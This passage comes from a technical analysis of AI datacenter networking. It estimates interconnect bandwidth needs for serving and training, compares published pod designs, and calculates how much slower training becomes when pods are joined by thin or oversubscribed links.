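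4. A reduce-scatter adds up the experts' outputs and returns each token's result to the chip that is handling its request.

In larger groups, sending each token only to the chips with its chosen experts saves bandwidth, but the traffic is still heavy. An activation in DeepSeek-V3 has 7,168 numbers. Suppose each token goes to eight experts on other chips as 8-bit numbers and the results come back as 16-bit numbers. That takes 7,168 × 8 × 3 bytes, or 172 kilobytes, per layer. Over 58 sparse layers, that is 10 megabytes per token. A chip that processes 9,000 tokens per second would have to send 90 gigabytes per second, or 720 Gb/s.

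This is a high estimate, because some experts will be on the token's own chip and software can avoid sending several copies of an activation to the same place. Still, 720 Gb/s is almost twice the scale-out bandwidth of a GB200 GPU and only a tenth of its NVLink bandwidth, so operators have a strong reason to keep all the experts of one copy of the model inside a pod. Expert parallelism therefore first creates demand for larger pods, and creates demand for high-bandwidth links between pods only when a copy of the model is too large for one pod.

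Delay matters too. The software that Ibarra and colleagues studied originally used separate all-gathers for the expert numbers and their weights. Google combined the two and saved about 80 microseconds per layer with DeepSeek-V3, or 4.6 milliseconds over 58 layers. That saving would hardly affect a training step of 1.4 seconds. But a user who receives 100 tokens per second gets one every 10 milliseconds, so 4.6 milliseconds is nearly half the time available for each token.

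### Separate machines for prompts and answers

A model reads all of a prompt's tokens in one pass but writes its answer one token at a time. Reading mostly keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, and writing its memory. In disaggregated serving, operators give the two jobs to different machines, which they can then choose and adjust separately. Google has done this in production for years, according to Ibarra and colleagues.

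When one machine reads the prompt and another writes the answer, the first must send the second the KV cache, which stores the attention keys and values for every token so that they don't have to be computed again. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each of 61 layers, which is 70 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, so a prompt of 100,000 tokens produces 7 GB. Sending that takes 0.14 s over one 400 Gb/s card and 1.1 s over a 50 Gb/s share of a front-end card. The user may notice a 1.1 s delay, although the sender can hide part of it by transferring each layer's data as soon as it is ready, and several chips can send at once.

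The average load is modest. The table compares it with the other kinds of serving traffic, assuming 9,000 tokens per second per chip.

| Traffic | Data per token | Average per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Text to and from users | 4 bytes | 0.3 Mb/s |
| KV cache, moved once | 70 kilobytes | 5 Gb/s |
| Activations to and from experts on other chips | 10 megabytes | 720 Gb/s |

The 5 Gb/s figure could easily be several times higher in practice. A chip that only reads prompts processes more tokens than one that also generates output, and many models cache more data per token. Llama 3.1 405B stores about 516 kilobytes per token, seven times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Even so, a few tens of Gb/s per chip would usually be enough, and the front-end storage network in NVIDIA's Rubin design offers 67 Gb/s.

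Operators may also move caches to storage and back, for example while an AI agent waits for a tool to finish. *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026) lists a dedicated storage system for KV caches among Google's new products. Moving caches to storage again requires better links than independent copies need, but it does not by itself require a training network.

### The main published designs

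The next table shows designs that companies use or sell for serving, with the TPU 8t for comparison. Bandwidth is one-way and per chip unless the table gives another unit.

| Design | Pod size | Within the pod | Between pods | Largest joined fabric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 servers without a scale-out network | 1 server | Not stated | 0.4 Tb/s per server, shared with storage and users | None for GPU traffic |
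| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 at CoreWeave | 72 | 14.4 Tb/s | Up to 1.6 Tb/s | 128,000 by design |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 at Google | 72 | 14.4 Tb/s | Not stated | 80,000 in one data center |
| Google TPU 8i | 1,152, of which 1,024 active | 9.6 Tb/s | Not stated | Not stated beyond the pod |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 6,144 | 11.2 Tb/s in total | No scale-out network | 6,144 |
| Google Ironwood | 9,216 | 4.8 Tb/s | 0.1 Tb/s | Not stated |
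| Google TPU 8t | 9,600 | 9.6 Tb/s | 0.4 Tb/s | 134,000 in one data center |

Google advertises 19.2 Tb/s within the pod for both of its new chips, but StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* points out that Google counts both directions. The table therefore lists half of that figure, and half of Ironwood's.

Pod size matters as much as the bandwidth between pods. The 10,368 chips in the earlier example made up 144 NVIDIA racks. The same number of chips would form about ten TPU 8i pods, two Maia 200 pods or slightly more than one TPU 8t pod. Chips in a pod can first combine their gradients over the fast links inside it, so a large pod has no more data to send to other pods than a small one. Each GB200 rack in the example had 28.8 Tb/s of outgoing bandwidth. A pod of 1,024 TPU 8i chips would match that with only 28 Gb/s per chip. Pods of about a thousand chips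 may therefore need far less bandwidth per chip than racks of 72.

### How Boardfly shortens the route

Google's standard pod for serving grew from 256 chips with Ironwood to 1,152 with the TPU 8i, as Bajarin (2026), in *Google’s TPU Strategy Offers a Clearer View of the Next AI Bottleneck*, reports from the company's launch slides. A torus of that size has long routes. Google instead connected the TPU 8i in a layout it calls Boardfly, which Gupta and Mugazambi describe in three levels:

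- A board has four chips and 16 links to the outside.
- A group has eight boards. Each board uses 11 of its 16 links to reach the other seven boards over copper cables.
- A pod has 36 groups, joined by fiber through optical circuit switches. Each group has 8 × 5 = 40 links left for this, enough for at least one to each of the 35 other groups.

The maximum of seven hops follows from these levels if any two chips on a board are one hop apart, as a caption in Gupta and Mugazambi's article suggests. A message may need one hop to the chip on its own board that has the right link, one to another board in the group, and one to the chip with the fiber to the destination group. Crossing the fiber is the fourth hop, and reaching the destination chip can take up to three more. The maximum in a torus of 1,024 chips is 16.

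For a rough idea of the benefit, suppose each hop takes one microsecond, the default that McClure and colleagues used for a link. DeepSeek-V3 needs two exchanges in each of its 58 sparse layers, or 116 per token. If every exchange had to wait for the longest route, hops would add 1.9 milliseconds per token in the torus and 0.8 in Boardfly. Google estimates that Boardfly cuts latency by up to 50% for communication-heavy work.

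Boardfly also has more bandwidth between the two halves of the network. With one link between every pair of groups, 18 × 18 = 324 links join two halves of 576 chips each, or 0.56 links per chip in each half. The torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips has 0.25. According to StorageReview, Boardfly sacrifices some bandwidth in ring-shaped operations, which is one reason Google kept the torus for training. The larger pod also has room for extra copies of popular experts, so a sudden demand for one of them is less likely to delay the other chips.

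### Does the TPU 8i connect to Virgo?

Google's launch texts do not establish whether TPU 8i racks connect to Virgo, the scale-out network that joins TPU 8t pods, and they give no rate for such a connection. Gupta and Mugazambi describe how TPU 8t racks connect to Virgo and to Jupiter, Google's front-end network, but they do not describe any TPU 8i connections outside the pod. Vahdat and Lohmeyer mention Virgo for the TPU 8t and for NVIDIA racks. xpu.pub describes Virgo as the network for training.

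There are some hints that the TPU 8i uses Virgo too. Siman-Tov and Singh call Virgo the foundation of Google's next accelerator designs and refer to "accelerator racks" in general. StorageReview says explicitly that Virgo connects both families of chips, but it cites no separate Google statement and gives no rate for the TPU 8i. But Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, explains that Google derived Virgo's bandwidth targets from the needs of trillion-parameter training. Even if the TPU 8i attaches to Virgo, Google may have given it fewer links than the training chip.

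A TPU 8i pod without Virgo might still be connected to other pods. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* reports that Google used its general data-center network to carry traffic between TPU pods before the TPU 8t. Bajarin gives the earlier rate as 100 Gb/s per chip for Ironwood. If Google kept that rate for the TPU 8i, a pod with 1,024 active chips would have 102 Tb/s of outgoing bandwidth, 3.6 times as much as a GB200 rack in the earlier example. At 400 Gb/s per chip, the pod would have 410 Tb/s, or 14 times as much as the rack.

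The front-end network may not be able to sustain such rates for a whole fleet, since it also carries storage and user traffic. StorageReview reports that Jupiter has a bisection bandwidth of 13 petabits per second in each data-center building, a little over a quarter of Virgo's 47. That is still a lot of capacity, but how much of it a training job could use would depend on how many links Google connected to the TPU 8i racks and on what else was using the network.

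Google announced two more systems in this generation on November 9, in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). The TPU 8i Max puts two TPU 8i chips into one package. According to Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, it provides twice the computing power, on-chip memory and memory bandwidth in the same rack space. The page doesn't claim the same for the network, and Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* lists the network as "not stated". If a rack's outgoing bandwidth stayed the same while its computing power doubled, the network would limit training sooner than with the TPU 8i.

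The TPU 8tx combines the silicon of the TPU 8t with a Boardfly network. Google intends it for confidential inference by governments and regulated companies, and also recommends it for small-scale training. Tom's Hardware gives neither its pod size nor its bandwidth between pods. A buyer can get the same silicon in a 9,600-chip torus or in a serving system, which makes it harder to guess a machine's network from its chip.

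Google's product page still marked all four systems "coming soon" in November 2026. Google sells Ironwood, its newest generally available TPU, for both training and inference. A full Ironwood pod has 9,216 chips, and optical switches can divide a TPU pod into smaller parts. Some of the TPUs serving users today may therefore be in hardware that Google also designed for training.

### Maia 200, a large pod without a scale-out network

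Microsoft designed the Maia 200 for inference and uses it, among other things, to serve OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) describes a network with two parts. Within each group of four chips, direct links without a switch carry the intense traffic from splitting individual model layers across chips. Two tiers of Ethernet switches then join up to 6,144 chips. The network card is built into the chip and can send 1.4 TB/s (11.2 Tb/s).

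Microsoft saved the cost of separate network cards and a separate scale-out network. Dighe and Levin argue that serving needs only moderate synchronization, so a training-grade network would add expense, power use and complexity for little benefit. They also note that a network built only from switches would need many extra ports and cables to handle the worst case, even for traffic between neighboring chips.

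Their reasoning supports the idea that inference fleets have simpler networks, but the result is quite unlike a collection of isolated racks. Dighe and Levin do not say how the 11.2 Tb/s is divided between the direct links and the switches. If only a tenth went to the switches, each chip would still have 1.1 Tb/s to the rest of the 6,144, almost three times the scale-out bandwidth of a GB200 GPU. An inspector who looked only for a scale-out network would find none and might wrongly conclude that the chips could not exchange gradients quickly. (Whether their arithmetic is suitable for training is another matter.)

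Dighe and Levin describe no accelerator network beyond 6,144 chips, so the limit may lie at the edge of the pod. A larger job would have to use Azure's ordinary data-center network between pods, at a rate they do not give.

### Training and serving on one network

Other operators put both kinds of work on the same network. The clearest example is CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs. CoreWeave's *5 Lessons from Building a Multi-plane Network Fabric for Agentic AI* describes a scale-out network that carries training, ordinary inference and AI agents at once, with no oversubscription at any layer. Its Vera Rubin racks have up to 1,600 Gb/s per GPU. A two-layer network can connect up to 128,000 GPUs, though CoreWeave does not claim to have a cluster of that size. A serving rack in this fleet would have the same connection as a training rack, so the owner could pool many serving racks without new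 cables.

CoreWeave's technical argument concerns AI agents, which may call a search tool, then another model, then another agent. An agent must wait for each reply before continuing, so the delays add up. If training traffic shares an oversubscribed link with the agent's requests, a burst of gradients can slow each step. A network with full capacity at every layer and software that steers traffic around congestion reduce the risk.

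This is a good reason for full bandwidth on a shared network, but a weaker one for a fleet that only serves, because an agent's requests and replies are mostly small and wouldn't have to compete with bursts of gradients. CoreWeave also has a commercial interest in the argument, since it developed this network with NVIDIA and sells access to it.

Google offers something similar to customers who rent NVIDIA machines. Vahdat and Lohmeyer write that Virgo can connect up to 80,000 GPUs in Vera Rubin racks within one data center and up to 960,000 across several sites. A customer might use these racks for training or serving.

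These two examples are evidence against the assumption that a 72-GPU rack used for serving normally has only low-bandwidth links to neighboring racks. They do not show that every owner buys the full network, which is a separate purchase.

### When the extra network pays for itself

A scale-out network may bring no benefit to an owner who will only ever serve. If the network costs 21.9% of a rack's price, as Feng and colleagues estimated, then one for the 144 racks in the earlier example, at $3 million each, would cost about $95 million. A training customer would benefit from it, since training can spend 30% of its running time transferring data, according to xpu.pub. An owner running independent copies could instead spend the money on 31 more racks and answer more users.

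A training network is worth more to an owner whose needs may change. Demand for serving varies over the day, and racks with a training network can do other work when it is low. Suppose racks would otherwise be idle for a share *x* of the time, training in those hours is worth as much as serving, and switching costs nothing. The network then raises the value of the racks' work by *x*/(1 − *x*), which covers a 21.9% higher price if *x* is at least 18%. The gain would be 43% with 30% idle time, but only 11% with 10%.

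The real threshold could be lower, because the owner also pays for buildings and power connections, which makes the network a smaller share of the total cost. It could be higher, because switching takes time and some training jobs do not need the network. The calculation also leaves out the value of being able to use the cluster for other work later. NVIDIA warns that a cluster without a compute network cannot be used for hybrid work such as fine-tuning a model, and that adding the network later may cause considerable downtime.

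A cloud company has particular reason to pay for flexibility because it cannot know what its next customer will want to run. A company such as Microsoft, which can plan on a steady flow of requests to its own services, has more reason to specialize. Vahdat argues for specialization at Google on the grounds that both new TPUs can run various workloads, but each is more efficient at the kind it was designed for. Google claims that the TPU 8i delivers 80% better performance per dollar than Ironwood in serving. That figure includes changes to the chip and its memory, so it does not show how much of the improvement comes from the network.

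Large serving fleets also contain machines originally bought for training. After newer chips replace them in the largest training runs, these machines can serve users for years, and their owners have little reason to remove a network they have already paid for.

### The share of each kind is unknown

No public count breaks down the world's serving capacity by network type. Even a complete list of chips would not provide one, because the same NVIDIA rack can have a full scale-out network or none, and Google sells TPU 8t silicon with two different layouts. Chips can also switch between training and serving, so a fixed division between the two would misrepresent some fleets. Ibarra and colleagues report that Anthropic has committed to more than a million Ironwood TPUs, about 400,000 of them bought and 600,000 rented, which it uses mainly for training but also for inference.

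The published designs are also a poor sample, because companies write about their largest and fastest networks to attract customers and have less reason to publicize a hall of servers with two ordinary network ports each. Such servers are probably more common than the table suggests. But only a few companies have fleets with enough chips for a very large training run, and several of them have published designs with large pods, fast scale-out networks or both. Judging a particular fleet would require knowing its pod size, the outgoing bandwidth of each pod and the capacity of the switches beyond it.

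## How much training speed is lost when pods are joined by thin links?

In the example of 144 racks with 72 chips each, every chip had its own 400 Gb/s connection to the other racks. The racks could exchange their gradients in 0.74 s while the chips computed for 1.43 s, so a step could take as little as 1.43 s. Many serving racks have less bandwidth, so the calculations below use three thinner networks.

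In the first case, each chip has a 400 Gb/s card, but the switches above the rack are oversubscribed at 7:1, which leaves 0.51 TB/s per rack. The second case has no scale-out network. A GB200 rack has 18 trays with four GPUs each, and if each tray has one 100 Gb/s front-end port, the rack can send 0.225 TB/s. In the third case, the rack shares a single 400 Gb/s link, or 0.05 TB/s.

### When every pod holds the whole model

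With data parallelism, each pod sends 2.67 TB per step, regardless of link bandwidth. Dividing this amount by the bandwidth gives the exchange time. The speeds in the table are relative to a step of 1.43 s. The higher figure assumes that the exchange overlaps completely with computation, and the lower figure assumes no overlap.

| Network | Bandwidth per pod | Exchange time | Speed, full overlap | Speed, no overlap |
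|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s per chip, non-blocking | 3.6 TB/s | 0.74 s | 100% | 66% |
| 7:1 oversubscription | 0.51 TB/s | 5.2 s | 28% | 22% |
| One 100 Gb/s port per tray | 0.225 TB/s | 11.8 s | 12% | 11% |
| One 400 Gb/s link per rack | 0.05 TB/s | 53 s | 2.7% | 2.6% |

Overlap hardly matters on the thinnest networks, because there is so little computation to overlap with.

Most of the pods in these cases add no speed. With 7:1 oversubscription, 40 pods would need 5.1 s to compute the same batch and slightly less to exchange gradients, so they would train as fast as all 144. With one port per tray, 18 pods would be enough. With one link per rack, five pods would take 43 s per step, which is faster than all 144, so the company could leave the other 139 racks serving users. Five pods would be faster because the traffic per pod rises from 1.6 times the gradient size with five pods to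 almost 2 times with 144.

### A pipeline across pods

Suppose the company instead divides the model's 61 layers among 16 pods. The 144 pods then hold nine copies of the model, and each pod has two kinds of data to send:

1. **Gradients.** A pod holds a sixteenth of the parameters, so its gradient is 84 GB instead of 1.34 TB. It combines this gradient with those of the eight other pods that hold the same layers, which takes 2 × 8/9 × 84 GB ≈ 0.15 TB.
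2. **Activations.** Each copy processes 60 million ÷ 9 ≈ 6.7 million tokens. For every token, a pod in the middle of the pipeline sends 7,168 values of two bytes to the next pod in the forward pass, and the same number back to the previous pod in the backward pass. That makes 6.7 million × 7,168 × 2 × 2 ≈ 0.19 TB.

The total traffic is 0.34 TB, an eighth of what it is with data parallelism alone. The transfers take 0.66 s with 7:1 oversubscription, 1.5 s with one port per tray and 6.8 s with one link per rack.

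A pipeline also causes idle time. The last pod can't start until the first data has passed through the other 15, and the first pod has to wait for the last gradients to come back. To shorten these waits, the software cuts each copy's share of the batch into micro-batches, which follow one another through the pipeline. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained its Llama 3 models, gives the ratio of idle time to computing time as

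**idle time ÷ compute time = (*p* − 1) ÷ (*V* × *M*)**

where *p* is the number of pipeline stages, *M* the number of micro-batches and *V* the number of separate pieces of the model that each stage holds. With 16 stages, 64 micro-batches of about 104,000 tokens and one piece per stage, the ratio is 15/64, or 23%. The chips then need 1.76 s per step even on a perfect network.

| Network | Transfer time | Shortest step | Speed, full overlap | Speed, no overlap |
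|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s per chip, non-blocking | 0.09 s | 1.76 s | 81% | 77% |
| 7:1 oversubscription | 0.66 s | 1.76 s | 81% | 59% |
| One 100 Gb/s port per tray | 1.5 s | 1.76 s | 81% | 44% |
| One 400 Gb/s link per rack | 6.8 s | 6.8 s | 21% | 17% |

The pipeline is slower than plain data parallelism on the full network, but it keeps three to eight times as much speed on the thin ones. The 81% for one port per tray is optimistic, because activations can be sent throughout the step but most gradients are ready only near its end. If the activations overlapped with computation and the gradients did not, the step would take 2.4 s and the speed would drop to 59%.

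Giving each pod two separate pieces of the model (*V* = 2) would halve the idle time, but the activations would then pass through every pod twice. With 7:1 oversubscription, the best possible speed still rises from 81% to 89%. With one port per tray, sending the extra traffic takes longer than the idle time saved, and the speed falls to 60%.

### Why the division of the model matters so much

The gradients that a pod sends depend on how many parameters it holds, and the activations depend on how many tokens pass through it. If there are many copies of the model, the traffic per pod is approximately

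**2 × *G*/*p* + 2 × *B* × *a* × *p*/*n***

where *G* is the size of the whole gradient, *B* the batch in tokens, *n* the number of pods and *a* the size of one token's activations, here 14,336 bytes. A longer pipeline leaves fewer parameters in each pod. It also leaves fewer copies of the model, so more tokens pass through each pod. The two terms are equal, and the total is smallest, when *p* is the square root of *G* × *n* ÷ (*B* × *a*). In the example that is 15 stages, so 16 is close to the best choice. Anything from 12 to 18 stages gives almost the same traffic.

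The saving is large because the model is sparse. All 671 billion parameters have gradients, but a token's activations are only 7,168 numbers, however many experts the model has.

Spreading the experts of one layer over several pods would be the worst choice. As calculated earlier, tokens sent to and from the experts create about 10 MB of traffic per token in the forward pass. If the backward pass creates the same amount, a pod with 417,000 tokens would send up to 8.3 TB per step, three times as much as with data parallelism. On the 7:1 network, that would take 16 s. Much of this time could not be overlapped with computation, because the next layer needs the results. *RailS* (2025), a paper on balancing this kind of traffic, puts the traffic's share of training step time at 40% to 60%. In the calculations here, each layer's experts therefore stay inside one pod.

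*CrossPipe* (2025) compared pipeline and data parallelism by simulating the training of Llama 3 405B across several data centers. With 4 GB/s between sites, pipeline parallelism was up to 3.05 times as fast as data parallelism. The gap narrowed as bandwidth grew and became negligible above 1,024 GB/s. At 64 GB/s, pipeline parallelism was 1.3 times slower than training at a single site. These figures don't transfer directly to racks, because they also depend on the batch and on how many chips share a link, but they show the same pattern. In simulations by Karfakis and colleagues, halving the bandwidth first slowed the divisions with many data-parallel copies and few pipeline stages.

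*GeoPipe* (Zhang, 2025) reports training a language model on Huawei's Ascend chips in several data centers joined by an optical network. An improved pipeline schedule, which overlapped transfers between sites with computation, reduced the ratio of idle time by up to 79%.

### Ten times as many pods

With 1,440 pods and the same batch, the computation takes only 0.14 s. Data parallelism gains nothing on thin links, since the gradient exchange takes as long as before. A pipeline with 16 stages and 90 copies does better, because each copy processes only 667,000 tokens and the activation traffic falls to a tenth. The gradient traffic is slightly higher, at 0.17 TB, and each pod sends 0.185 TB in total.

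With micro-batches of 104,000 tokens, each copy would have only about six, and the chips would be idle for 2.3 times as long as they compute. A step would take 0.48 s even with unlimited bandwidth. Smaller micro-batches would reduce the idle time, but they would also make the matrix multiplications smaller and less efficient. Anthony and colleagues found that AMD's MI300X needs about 200 billion operations per multiplication to reach its peak rate. With 64 micro-batches per copy, each micro-batch would have about 10,400 tokens and each expert would receive about 330 of them, so one multiplication in an expert would take only about 10 billion operations.

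The next table assumes full overlap. Speeds are relative to that of 144 pods using data parallelism on the full network, so perfect scaling to ten times as many chips would give a speed of 10.

| Network | Data parallelism: step | Speed | 16-stage pipeline: step | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s per chip, non-blocking | 0.75 s | 1.9 | 0.48 s | 3.0 |
| 7:1 oversubscription | 5.2 s | 0.27 | 0.48 s | 3.0 |
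| One 100 Gb/s port per tray | 11.9 s | 0.12 | 0.82 s | 1.7 |
| One 400 Gb/s link per rack | 54 s | 0.03 | 3.7 s | 0.39 |

At this scale the pipeline is faster even on the full network. But with one link per rack, more than 100,000 chips would train at less than half the speed of 10,368 well-connected ones. A pipeline of 48 stages would reduce the traffic further, but the model has only 61 layers, so some pods would hold two layers and others one. The pods with one layer would spend about half their time waiting.

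### Larger batches

A larger batch gives the chips more to compute per exchange. With data parallelism across 144 pods, the computation would take as long as the exchange at a batch size of about 220 million tokens on the 7:1 network, 500 million with one port per tray, and 2.2 billion with one link per rack.

The chips would then be fully busy, but the model would learn less from each token. If the critical batch size is 180 million tokens, as estimated earlier, training would reach a given quality at 60%, 35% and 10% of the original speed. That is two to four times as fast as with 60 million tokens per step. But the largest batch that Khona and colleagues tested was 100 million tokens, which would give speeds of 39%, 17% and 4%.

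A pipeline gains less from larger batches because its activation traffic grows with the number of tokens. With one link per rack, sending the activations takes 3.8 s for every 1.43 s of computation, so computation cannot exceed 37% of its full-network rate, however large the batch.

*RATrain* (2026) shows how well training can scale when the batch grows with the machine. The paper describes training software for a supercomputer with limited bandwidth, built from Chinese MT-3000 processors. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 256 to 1,024 of the processors' compute clusters, with the same amount of work for each copy of the model. The batch grew from about 4 to 17 million tokens, while the time per step rose only from 144.3 to 148.8 s, so throughput in tokens per second increased 3.88 times. The experiment did not test whether the model learned as much from each token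 with the larger batch.

Anthony and colleagues also treat batch size as a limit on how large a cluster can usefully be. They used batches of 16 million tokens per step for most of their run and 30 million later.

### Smaller numbers

Sending gradients at lower precision reduces the traffic without changing the batch. The table shows the best possible speed for data parallelism on 144 pods.

| Bits per value | 7:1 oversubscription | One port per tray | One link per rack |
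|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 14% | 6% | 1.3% |
| 16 | 28% | 12% | 2.7% |
| 8 | 55% | 24% | 5% |
| 4 | 100% | 48% | 11% |

Going from 16 to 4 bits would remove the entire loss on the 7:1 network if compressing the values took no time and did no harm. That is a strong assumption, because rounding errors can accumulate when thousands of chips add up their gradients. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta's engineers had to fix several numerical problems, and that they summed gradients across copies at 32 bits to make sure training converged. If the gradients used 32 bits and the updated parameters returned at 16, the example's traffic would rise by half and the speed on the 7:1 network would fall to 18%.

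A pipeline can also send its activations at lower precision. With one link per rack, using 8 bits for both activations and gradients would cut transfer time from 6.8 s to 3.4 s and double the best possible speed to 42%.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formulas assume that traffic spreads evenly over all available links. In practice, switches often assign each flow of data to a path by a fixed rule, so several large flows can end up on the same link while other links are empty. The resulting congestion can only increase the losses in the tables. Meta reduced this problem for Llama 3 by splitting the traffic between two GPUs into 16 flows.

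Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, warned that irregular storage traffic on a shared front-end network would delay the gradient exchange and therefore every chip in the job. User traffic would cause the same problem if racks continued to serve some users during training.

Latency matters less than bandwidth, because the transfers in the example take much longer than the delays between buildings. This holds even though *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Meta's network for Llama 4, latency between GPUs in different buildings is 30 times that within a rack. In the simulations of *CrossPipe*, latencies of 4 to 128 milliseconds had little effect because the forward pass of a single pipeline stage took about 109 milliseconds.

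The pipeline adds two further delays. The first micro-batch has to cross 15 links on the way forward and 15 on the way back, carrying 1.5 GB each time, which adds 0.2 s to the step with one port per tray. The 61 layers also don't divide evenly among 16 pods. Thirteen pods would hold four layers and three would hold three, so the fuller pods would take about 5% longer than the average, and the others would have to wait for them.

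### The Llama 3 network

Meta trained Llama 3 405B in 2024 on a network with 7:1 oversubscription, and it worked well. This is consistent with the 28% in the first table because the narrow layer was in a different place. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 192 racks of 16 GPUs formed a group of 3,072 GPUs with full bandwidth between them. Eight such groups made up a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs, and only the top layer, which joined the groups, was oversubscribed.

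Meta trained the model on up to 16,384 of these GPUs. It split each layer across the eight GPUs of a server and divided the sequence of layers into 16 pipeline stages, so one copy of the model needed 128 GPUs and fit easily inside a group. Data parallelism was the outermost division, so it could span groups.

| GPUs | Copies of the model | Sequence length | Sequences per copy | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
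| 8,192 | 64 | 8,192 tokens | 32 | 43% |
| 16,384 | 128 | 8,192 tokens | 16 | 41% |
| 16,384 | 8 | 131,072 tokens | 16 | 38% |

In the last row, each copy used 2,048 GPUs, because Meta also divided the long sequences among 16 groups of chips.

Doubling the number of GPUs reduced utilization by only two percentage points. Meta attributed this drop to the smaller batch per copy of the model, and the pipeline formula can explain why a smaller batch lowers utilization. With 16 sequences, 16 stages and one piece of the model per stage, the chips would be idle for 15/16 as long as they computed. Meta reduced this idle time by giving each stage several pieces.

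The narrow layer did little harm because, by a rough estimate, sending data through it took much less time than a training step. If each GPU had a 400 Gb/s connection, a group of 3,072 could send 22 TB/s through the oversubscribed layer. The job spanned at least six groups. If each group first added up its own gradients, it would send about 2 TB per step to the others, assuming 32-bit gradients and 16-bit parameters. That would take 0.09 s, while a step took about 6.2 s at the reported 400 trillion operations per second per GPU.

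Patel and Nishball describe how such a grouped exchange works. Each group performs a reduce-scatter internally, which leaves every chip with the group's sum for one part of the gradient. Chips responsible for the same part then perform an all-reduce across the groups. Finally, each group shares the results internally with an all-gather.

The same method would prevent the slowdown in the example of 144 racks. If the racks formed four groups of 36, with full bandwidth inside each group and 7:1 oversubscription between groups, the exchange would take about 0.73 s within the groups and 0.11 s between them. The total of about 0.84 s is well below the 1.43 s of computation, so 7:1 oversubscription between groups of 2,592 chips would not slow training, whereas the same ratio between racks of 72 chips would reduce the speed by almost three quarters.

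Group size also explains why engineers usually run data parallelism between groups, even though a pipeline sends much less in the 144-pod example. Between four large groups, data parallelism would send 2.0 TB per group and a four-stage pipeline would send 1.7 TB, so the pipeline would save little traffic and add idle time. Gradient traffic is also easier to overlap with computation, according to both Meta papers.

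The Llama 3 results are not a controlled test, because Meta did not report the same run on a non-blocking network. Meta chose a less oversubscribed network for Llama 4, which it trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. Si and colleagues report that the oversubscription ratio between zones in a building fell from 7:1 to 2.8:1, and that traffic between buildings had the same ratio. They say the change was meant to better support large jobs that combine several kinds of parallelism. If every rack in the example had a 2.8:1 ratio, the exchange would take 2.1 s and the speed would be at most 69%.

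Some companies went further and joined their groups over the front-end network. Patel and Nishball wrote in 2024 that one major firm was training this way because front-end links cost much less and already ran between its buildings. They expected the savings to shrink as sparse models increased gradient traffic, and thought the front-end network might eventually need as much bandwidth as the scale-out network it replaced.

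### Rail-only networks

A rail-only network lacks connections between rails but keeps the full bandwidth within each rail, so it isn't thin in the same sense. The exchange in the example would still take 0.74 s, because each chip combines its 1/72 of the gradient only with chips on its own rail.

*Rail-only* (Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2023) proposed the design and tested it with a mathematical model of training time. In these tests, the design performed as well as a full rail-optimized network for AI models without experts, and it cost 38% to 77% less. The mathematical model's estimates of chip utilization differed from published results by 1.8% for a trillion-parameter GPT model and by 10.8% for a 22-billion-parameter one.

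Traffic between experts can cross rails through the scale-up network, which slows it by roughly the ratio of scale-out to scale-up bandwidth. Wang and colleagues put the slowdown at 8.2% for servers with A100 GPUs and 11.2% for servers with H100s. By the same rule, it would be about 6% for a GB200 rack and 11% for a Vera Rubin rack. The slowdown applies only to the all-to-all traffic, which made up 27% of the total in their example.

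Feng and colleagues object that rail-only and similar designs do not account for the newest training jobs, especially those that use expert parallelism. Wang and colleagues did consider experts, but their example was a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 16 servers, and they assumed tokens were spread evenly. The objection is therefore reasonable for very large models whose experts span many pods, but it matters less when each layer's experts fit in one rack.

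In a training run at Zyphra, Anthony and colleagues found that 3.2 Tb/s per eight-GPU server was enough to overlap communication with computation comfortably for all but extremely small models, though their model sent no expert traffic between servers. They expected a slight penalty from the rail-only layout but give no figure for it.

### Tests with different bandwidths

Wang and colleagues also modeled different bandwidths between pods. For a GPT model with a trillion parameters, raising the bandwidth from 100 to 400 Gb/s per GPU improved the time per step by 35.9% with pods of eight GPUs, but by only 8.0% with pods of 256. They also compared training on 32,768 GPUs with training on an ideal machine, in which one scale-up network joined all the GPUs. With pods of eight, training ran at 65% of the ideal speed when the batch was 256 sequences and at 85% when it was 4,096. With pods of 256,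 the figures were 95% and 99%. These results were for a dense model, which puts less load on the network than a sparse one.

*Memory and Bandwidth are All You Need for Fully Sharded Data Parallel* (2025) reports experiments on real clusters using a form of data parallelism in which the GPUs split the parameters as well as the data, and gather the parameters when needed. Clusters with more bandwidth between servers consistently achieved higher utilization. Adding GPUs could reduce efficiency, mainly because gathering the parameters took time. Longer sequences improved efficiency by giving each GPU more to compute.

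The most detailed study of oversubscription, *MonkeyTree* (Zabreyko, Wang and Ghobadi, 2026), simulated clusters shared by many jobs, with up to 2,048 H200 GPUs at 400 Gb/s each. On 1,024 GPUs with 4:1 oversubscription, jobs took 26% longer on average, even when software chose their network paths carefully. They slowed down because the scheduler had scattered them over many racks, so too many competed for the same uplinks.

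The MonkeyTree system moves parts of jobs between racks to keep the number of data flows leaving each rack below the rack's number of uplinks. If a job's ring-shaped all-reduce visits all of its machines in one rack before moving on, only one flow leaves that rack, however many of the job's machines it contains. With 2,048 GPUs and 16:1 oversubscription, the average slowdown was below 0.3%, and the 99th-percentile completion time was within 5% of that on a full-bandwidth network.

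The oversubscription ratio alone predicted the loss of speed poorly. At 4:1, with the path-selection software, the 99th-percentile slowdown was 10% when racks held 256 GPUs and 27% when they held 128. Assigning paths by simple hashing slowed jobs by up to 50% on average, even without oversubscription.

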